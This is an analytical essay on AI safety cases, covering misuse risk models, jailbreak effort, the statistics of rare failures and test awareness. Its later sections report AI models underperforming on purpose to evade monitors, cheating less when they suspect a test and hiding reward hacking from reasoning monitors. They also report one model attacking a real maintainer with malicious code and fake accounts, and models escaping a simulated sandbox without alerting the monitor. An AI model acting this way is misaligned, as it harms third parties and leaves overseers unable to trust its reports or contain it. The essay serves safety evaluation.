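The middle claim takes the most work. The developer pays a red team to attack the system and get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long each answer takes. The red team members hold no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer to see the model released. They know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would. Instead of banning them during the main test, the developer adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. It estimates this penalty in a separate test of how hard it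 is to open a new account.

A formula turns those times into a risk:

Expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how long people keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance that someone who works for time *t* succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries, whether they give up early or persist. The developer calculates the harm with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

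Safeguards come in as lost time. Someone who makes *Q* useful requests a day would need *r/Q* days for *r* requests to an unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards takes another *E(r)* days, then:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten novices a year make an attempt, each gives up after 100 days, and each successful attempt kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that T is 100 added deaths a year, which is far more than any developer should accept.

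| | Chance of success after 100 days | Expected deaths a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 10 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 200 | 190 |
| Protected assistant | 0.5% | 50 | 40 |

The figure for the protected assistant assumes that a novice spends one day evading the safeguards for each day of useful work. In 100 days, the novice therefore makes only as much progress as in 50 days with the unprotected assistant, which gives a 0.5% chance of success. The protected assistant adds 40 deaths, which is below T, so the developer can release it.

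If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on any request, evasion takes no effort. The added harm then rises toward 190, but gradually, because novices still need weeks or months of work. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with their own example figures and found that the risk took three months to pass the threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which leaves two months to spare. If novices could do the damage within days of getting the jailbreak, a one-month response would come too late, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

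The numbers that come from experts are the weakest part of the safety case. No test can measure how many people will try to make a weapon next year or how long they will persist. "Expert assessment" is the only evidence listed for the model's assumptions and inputs. If the true number of attempts in the invented example were 30 instead of ten, the assistant would add 120 deaths, which is over the threshold. The same model produces the three-month delay, so a bad estimate could use up both the safety margin and the response time. The model also holds the number of attempts fixed, although an assistant that makes weapons easier to build could lead more people to try.

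Clymer and colleagues call the formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them cautious. If the assumptions are so cautious that the results are always alarming, however, people will soon ignore the model. A decision-maker could reasonably ask for the result under both the best-guess and the worst plausible inputs, and for the spread of the experts' estimates.

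The claim that the developer will respond within a month is also weak, because the evidence for it is the developer's own written policy. Practice runs and past incidents would be better evidence. Anthropic, for example, restored Fable 5 with a new classifier 19 days after withdrawing it.

### Keeping the case current

The developer in this example keeps the red team working after release and lets it search the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks, as a criminal would. It needs to watch the other assumptions in the same way. For each one, it can write down in advance what to measure and what result would reopen the case. A list for the worked example might look like this:

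| Assumption | What to watch | When to reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the safeguards takes novices a long time | The red team's times, and jailbreaks on sale or in public | The forecast for the next month reaches T |
| The developer can respond within a month | Practice runs and real incidents | Any response takes longer |
| A serious attempt takes at least two weeks | Trials with newer tools | Novices finish key steps much faster |
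| Deployed safeguards match the tested ones | The share of traffic that skips the classifiers | Any exemption that the case does not mention |

An expiry date covers whatever the list leaves out. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues propose approving a system for a fixed period and requiring a new assessment before the approval is extended. The template by Goemans and colleagues has a revision protocol for updating the case when the threats change and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline quickly.

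Evidence also needs dates, because some of it goes out of date. The misuse example argues partly that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour well enough to pass safety testing, and it cites research from 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when pushed to evade the monitors. A developer could therefore no longer copy the earlier claim into a new case, even though the finding does not show that Astra underperforms unprompted.

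A new model is the most obvious trigger for revisiting a safety case. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) set conditions under which the same argument would cover later models. Opus 4.1 met them, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. It did so in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, rating the risk of sabotage by the model as very low, but higher than before.

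The policy is looser about safeguards. Anthropic promises either to keep to the practices described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. A safeguard that the argument depends on could therefore lapse for months before outside readers learned of it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report disclosed that the bioweapon filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, nearly twice the longest gap the policy allows between reports. Counting the traffic that skipped the filters could have revealed the problem within a day, while a regular reporting schedule would not have been enough.

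### What developers publish

Anthropic's reports come closest to a safety case. The first under its current policy, *Risk Report* (February 2026), runs to about 100 pages and covers sabotage by the model, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat. For each, it describes the threat, evidence, safeguards and remaining risk. The sabotage chapter argues clearly that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests found none, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not have undermined those tests, and that the model has limited ability to reason in secret or carry out long tasks. It then goes through eight specific ways sabotage could happen.

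The ratings are harder to use because they come without odds. The February report rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" and the August report raised it to "low", but it is hard to tell how much the risk had grown. The list of threats may also be too short. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that cyberattacks were still not among the core threats in August. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that cyber abilities drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else, though they have no chapter or rating of their own. Another reader's analysis, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, divides the August argument by whether harm comes through one of the eight listed pathways and whether the misalignment arises by itself or someone engineers it. It finds the arguments for two of the resulting low-risk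 claims unsatisfying.

The most thorough public test of one of these arguments is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

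The survey asked whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not "very low". Five of them at first gave a different answer. After Anthropic followed up, four of the five chose "unlikely" and one never answered the question directly. METR also found steps missing from the argument. Anthropic had not shown that models would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research, and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

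METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic reached the right conclusion with an inadequate argument, which would have looked just as convincing for a dangerous model. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public use as evidence.

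OpenAI publishes a lot of evidence but less argument. Its safety overview for Astra lists seven findings, most of them improvements over its predecessor, Sol. A safety case would have to explain how the findings together show that the risk is acceptable, and whether any of them undermines another. For example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which might explain the drop. If a monitor that reads the reasoning caught 90% of Sol's bad actions but only 45% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if the two models behaved equally badly.

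Those percentages are hypothetical, and OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests of whether it respects security boundaries. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing the unfavorable finding alongside the favorable ones, which is roughly the purpose of a list of defeaters. But the overview never connects the two findings, so readers have to notice the problem themselves and guess at the answer.

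*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case that Google DeepMind wants to write for misuse. An inability case relies on tests of dangerous capabilities. When an inability case fails, the second kind relies on safeguards. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expected the same order. The paper describes the parts of such cases in general but does not fill them in for a Gemini model about to go on sale.

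### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety assurance, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the practice. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In aviation, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the last aircraft leaves service. An engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout the process, and the final tests are only one part of the argument. AI safety cases usually begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers could not find a serious problem.

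They also leave out routine tools of safety engineering. One is the hazard log, a running list of everything that could cause harm, with somebody responsible for each entry. Another is the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which obliges a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A threshold is less strict. In the invented example above, the developer could stop at 40 added deaths because the limit was 100, but the British rule would also require it to add any cheap safeguard that brought the figure down to 20.

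Some of their objections matter even though they look pedantic. In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues support the claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, and Feakins and colleagues object that the notation requires an argument between the two. The evidence consists of a monitoring plan, a protocol for revising the case and a protocol for emergencies. These show that the developer would try to notice an attack and respond, but they support the claim only if attacks develop slowly enough for that to work. Writing the missing argument would have required stating that condition. Goemans and colleagues list fast attacks as a defeater but don't answer it.

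AI researchers can fairly reply that models are harder to predict than engines. Engineers know a lot about how the shape of a turbine blade affects its chance of cracking. Nobody can predict nearly as well which abilities or habits a training run will produce, so a safety case for AI has to rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their own field's quantitative methods to work poorly on such systems. The AI literature also focuses less on the day of release than they suggest. The misuse example includes testing throughout deployment, and OpenAI's September 2026 proposals would require a safety case for training runs.

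Their own example leaves much to be done. It is a GSN diagram whose top goal, that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", has no probability or time limit. Below that goal are two dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model that hides its real aims. Each has separate branches for development, deployment and the period afterwards. The evidence comes from published research, not from tests of a particular system, so the diagram shows where evidence from development would go but not how much would be enough.

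Even so, they are right that something important is missing. The misuse example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues takes the trained model as given. An appendix mentions that developers could remove dangerous material from the training data and says that how well this works is an open question, but the case doesn't require the developer to explain why it did or didn't try. A case begun before training would have presented that choice to a decision-maker while it was still easy to change. By the time someone writes a case for release, reversing that choice could mean retraining the model.

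## What testing can show about rare failures

A safety case that starts from a finished model depends heavily on tests, many of which find few failures or none. To turn such a result into a claim about harm, the writer multiplies the failure rate (the share of uses in which the system does the harmful thing) by the exposure (the number of uses) to get the expected number of failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million. That model gives one harmful answer a day on average, but a tester who tried 1,000 queries would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

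One failure a day may be acceptable if the failure is a rude reply, but severe harms have to be extremely rare. In the sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths had to be below one in ten million. If a model performs a million tasks a day and any of them could cause the event, the chance per task must be below about 3 in 10,000 trillion. Most tasks could never cause it, but even if only 100 a day could, the limit for each would be about 3 in a trillion.

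The rate and the exposure also have to use the same unit. The unit could be one response or a whole task that takes many turns (Zhao 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*). An agent that fails once in a million steps and takes 1,000 steps per task fails in about one task in 1,000.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials, drawn at random from the way people will really use the model, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of one clean trial is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

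(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 every ten days |

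Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, so a test with 10,000 trials is large. Yet a model that passes it may never fail or may fail 300 times a day, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10 million would take 47 million trials instead of 30 million. If the developer retrains the model to fix the failure, the earlier trials don't establish the new model's failure rate, because they tested the old version.

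Testing also depends on recognising the failures. If an automated grader misses half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will produce 3,000 false alarms in 30 million trials, and people will have to check every flagged answer to find any real failures.

The formula also doesn't apply to most red-teaming, because red teams choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble. Zhao separates tests meant to find faults from tests meant to estimate how often faults cause failures. In an old study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of problems a red team has fixed therefore doesn't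 show how much it has reduced the failure rate.

An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate among some users. If one user in 10,000 works in a way that causes a failure once in 1,000 tasks, and nobody else sees any failures, the overall rate is only 1 in 10 million tasks.

### Why the 1993 papers were pessimistic

The upper limit doesn't say how likely the model is to keep working. A Bayesian calculation does, but it needs a *prior*, a statement of what the tester believed before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that *m* more trials will be clean after *n* clean ones is:

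(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After a long run of clean trials, the tester should expect only about even odds that another run of the same length will also be clean. After 10,000 clean trials, for example, the chance that the next 10,000 are all clean is about one half. If the system then handles a million tasks on its first day, the chance that it completes them all without a failure is about 1%.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini derived the same result for software that runs continuously. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, although the rule excluded software faults. That rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An assessor with no other evidence would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours,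 or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion failure-free hours.

They examined the other evidence an engineer might use and found that none of it closes the gap. Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose about 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software, which may not match the real world.

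Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others can outvote one that fails. This would give very high reliability if the versions failed independently, but Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible experiment could justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

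Both papers leave open the possibility that highly reliable software can exist. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some products achieve it, and that users find out after years of operation. They object to claiming it beforehand. They recommend designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on a reliability figure that can't be proven. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

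AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If a short test question costs one cent, 30 million of them cost $300,000, which a large developer can easily afford. At $5 each, 30 million agent tasks would cost $150 million. These prices are illustrative, but they suggest that developers can afford enough tests to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10 million for simple chat, and can barely afford enough for agents. They couldn't afford to demonstrate rates of a few in a trillion for either. All this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

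### Cautious use of prior evidence

Since testing alone can't support a very low failure rate, the rest of the confidence has to come from what people knew before the test. But an assessor can pick a prior that gives the desired answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method that limits this freedom, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them.

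Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a simple version. Before testing, the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is no higher than a looser bound, b. In the least favourable case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and a system that misses the bound only just misses it, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After *n* clean trials, the confidence in the bound is then at least:

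θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, the bound is 1 in a million, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the model meets the goal. After 10,000 clean trials, the assessor can be 90.1% confident that the failure rate is below the bound. Reaching 95% takes about 830,000 clean trials. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 3.3 million to reach 95%, slightly more than the 3 million required by the simple formula, which uses no prior.

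So the method can save a lot of testing, but only for someone who was already nearly convinced. For aircraft or reactor software, that confidence might come from analysis of the code and from similar systems with long records. It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in a new frontier model, whose abilities surprise even its developer. For AI, the method may be most useful for showing how much of a claim comes from the prior. If a safety case reports 95% confidence after 10,000 clean trials, nearly all of that confidence came from other sources, and a reviewer should ask what they were.

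The calculation is also less cautious than it sounds if the trials aren't independent. Salako and Zhao found that once an assessor allows for dependence, more clean tests can eventually lower confidence in the system, because a long clean run is also what one would expect if failures came in clusters that the test happened to miss. In some cases a few isolated failures are more reassuring than none, presumably because they count against clustering. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to the worst-case chance that a given number of future uses will be free of failures. They also warn that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

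*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) connects these calculations to gradual release, in which the early stages contain the risk while safe operation builds up the evidence for larger ones. Under the formula from the uniform prior, a developer that doubles total use at each stage has about a 50% chance of completing each stage without a failure. If each stage adds only 10% to the total so far, the chance rises to about 91%, but the release is much slower. That pace might suit a vehicle that stays on the road for years, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and some of the evidence from the old model doesn't carry over to the new one.

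### Estimating failures that testers have not seen

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to predict failure rates by counting failures. The method takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. Automated graders then count the bad replies. The research covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. Other recent methods try to do better than counting.

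The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Some predictions for more common behaviours were also badly wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search, was 21 times as common in real use of GPT-5.4 as predicted (35.2 per 100,000 against 1.7). Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better on most of the behaviours that changed a lot.

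Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even a query it refuses has some chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A tester can measure this probability for each query in a small set, look at how quickly it rises among the worst queries, and predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

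Suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries. The threshold for the worst 1% is an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and for the worst 0.1% it is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, as the queries became ten times rarer. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by the same proportion:

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−6 (measured) |
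| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−4 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or about 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or about 1.7% (forecast) |

No query in the test came close to working reliably, but someone with 100,000 similar queries should expect one of them to work about once in 60 attempts. These figures are invented, and the real method takes logarithms twice and then fits a line to the ten worst queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods, gives a reason to expect those points to fall on a straight line but doesn't guarantee it.

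Jones and colleagues tested four Claude models on model-written queries asking for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Using 900 queries, they forecast the worst result among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that accurate, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but a decision-maker with a strict limit should leave a margin of more than a factor of ten.

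Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, a probability that takes little compute to calculate, rather than the chance that it would produce useful instructions in general. A smaller experiment with complete answers also gave fairly good forecasts. The larger problem is the assumption that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, because real attackers change their approach when something fails. The forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while a model that receives a billion queries gets a million times as many as a test with 1,000.

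Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied a narrower problem, the chance that a small model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular rare token. The prompts came from eight artificial sources, so the right answers were known. The paper compared methods that search for prompts that make the token more likely, then correct for having searched, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. On one model, the average error was 6.5 for a constant guess, 3.8 for the best method based on internal activity and 2.2 for the best search method.

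Both approaches have trouble with the rarest cases. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the search often finds no triggering input and so gives an estimate of zero, while the other approach tends to overestimate. An estimate of zero is the more dangerous mistake because it is falsely reassuring.

Angell and colleagues correct for searching by using *importance sampling* on whole answers. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect answers from it, and weight each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000, each instance counts as 1/5,000, and the weighted average estimates the original's rate. They could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.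 Ordinary sampling would have a 5% chance of finding such a failure at least once in that many attempts.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most frontier models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that doesn't need the weights and works in stages. Testers keep the prompts that produced the worst answers, generate similar prompts whose answers are at least as bad, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, five stages reach events with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The researchers tried this on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. But the behaviours they measured were extremely long or repetitive answers, and the prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's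 vocabulary. The researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

These methods can save a lot of computing, and a developer should use them to look for trouble, but they are much weaker as support for a claim of safety. They need fewer trials because they make assumptions about the shape of the unseen part of the distribution, and the only way to check those assumptions is to run the trials they skip. None has come close to the rates of a few in a trillion that a catastrophic harm might require.

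### When failures come together

Every copy of a model has the same weights, and therefore the same faults. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models huge numbers of variations on simple maths problems. On one problem, about 82% of the failures by a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. Taking a majority vote among several answers from the same model removed random mistakes but left consistent ones like these. They used such patterns to concentrate their tests on the inputs most likely to cause failures, which in the best case cut the number of trials needed by a factor of 156.

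The pattern makes a clean result less informative for a tester who doesn't know about it. Suppose 10,000 trials consist of 100 tasks, each reworded 100 times. If the wording makes no difference, the tester has in effect run only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3% instead of 0.03%. At a million tasks a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day instead of 300. The right limit is usually somewhere between the two, because wording often matters. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test report should therefore give the number of distinct tasks as well as the number of trials.

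Shared faults also affect when failures happen. At a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10 million means 365 failures in ten years. If the failures are independent, they come about ten days apart on average, and the developer can investigate the first few and fix the cause. If they all depend on the same trigger, such as a change to a popular website that agents use, all 365 could happen on the same day. The average rate would be the same, but that many incidents at once would overwhelm a response team that can handle one every ten days.

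Adding a second model as a backup helps less than it seems to, even if a different team builds it. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one system fails, the input is more likely to be hard and the other system is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two systems fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each system then fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs. If their failures are independent among the hard inputs, both fail together on 1 in 10,000 inputs. That is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs, when both would fail together on one in a million.

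Deliberate attacks break the independence assumption most severely, because attackers can try again and share what works. Angell and colleagues gave several small models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely response, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A persistent attacker is therefore much more likely to get a harmful answer than an ordinary user who asks the same model once.

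Once an attacker has found a jailbreak that works every time, the earlier failure rate no longer applies to anyone who copies it. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a day and each new attempt has a 1 in 10 million chance of finding such a jailbreak. The first success will take nearly three years on average. If the attacker posts it online and 5,000 people use it before the developer blocks it, that one success leads to 5,000 failures. For misuse, the red-team times and response times in the example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues are therefore more useful than a failure rate per attempt.

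## When test results do not carry over to real use

All these calculations assume that the model and its users behave the same way in real use as in the tests. That is reasonable for a reactor's shutdown software, which cannot distinguish a test from an emergency. It is less reasonable for frontier models, because they can often detect that they are being tested, and people who want to misuse them will try things that the testers did not.

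### Test awareness

Test awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

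Mythos 5.2 wrote that it might be in a test in 96% of runs, so nearly all the evidence from this test comes from runs in which it had a possible reason to behave better than usual. The suspicion may not have changed its behaviour, since a model can raise the possibility and then carry on as it would have anyway. If testers discarded those runs, only 40 out of 1,000 would remain. Even if there were no failures in those 40, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 7%, and the model might have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down.

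To correct for test awareness, a developer needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested, and how often it suspects this in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) made a rough attempt to measure the change in behaviour by putting models in an obvious trap where they could cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, which said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, so the exact numbers may not hold up.

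Tests can understate how often a model cheats in real use if it cheats less when it suspects a test. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs but only 20% of real tasks, testers will measure a cheating rate of about 8%, while the rate in real use will be about 29%. If it is suspicious equally often in both settings, the two rates will be the same.

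Anthropic has looked for signs of test awareness inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, a decision-maker knows the results may be biased but can't correct for the bias.

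It is also hard to tell whether a new model is an improvement. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to plant malicious code with third parties unconnected to the challenge. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

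A model may also behave worse in a test because it treats the test as fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might have been more careful on the real internet.

The attacks still matter, because models also make the opposite mistake of treating real targets as simulated. In AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, while describing its targets as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more break-ins, which happened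 during tests whose instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

### Misleading indicators

Testers often measure something easier than the behaviour they care about, such as what a model says it should do. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, so it would have passed a safety test made up of such questions. But when it continued the task with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

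Training can also ruin an indicator that used to work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without really doing the task. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of reward hacking, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

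If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who watched only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't give the rate for Gemini 4 Argon.

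In a safety case, a fall in reported misbehaviour is weak evidence unless somebody has also checked the work itself. Such checks can be difficult. When automated graders flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice at first thought the graders had bugs, because the model's account of its solution seemed honest. But the numbers in that account differed slightly from the ones in the model's code.

### Weak elicitation and persistent attackers

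Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers may do it badly, and a model may underperform on purpose, as Astra could when pushed. At the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence of models doing this spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

Refusals can hide an ability in the same way. In another AISI test, Mythos 5.2 had to break out of a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that could see its actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, the model refused to try in 64% of runs. It escaped undetected in 45% of the runs it attempted, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Its success rate across all runs was therefore only about 16%.

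A developer could quote either number. The 16% describes what happens when someone asks once and accepts a refusal. The 45% is a better guide to what happens when someone has found a way around the refusals, although it could be skewed if the model refused the runs in which it would have done unusually well or badly. A safety case should use the higher figure unless the developer has separate evidence that the refusals will hold up under attack. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

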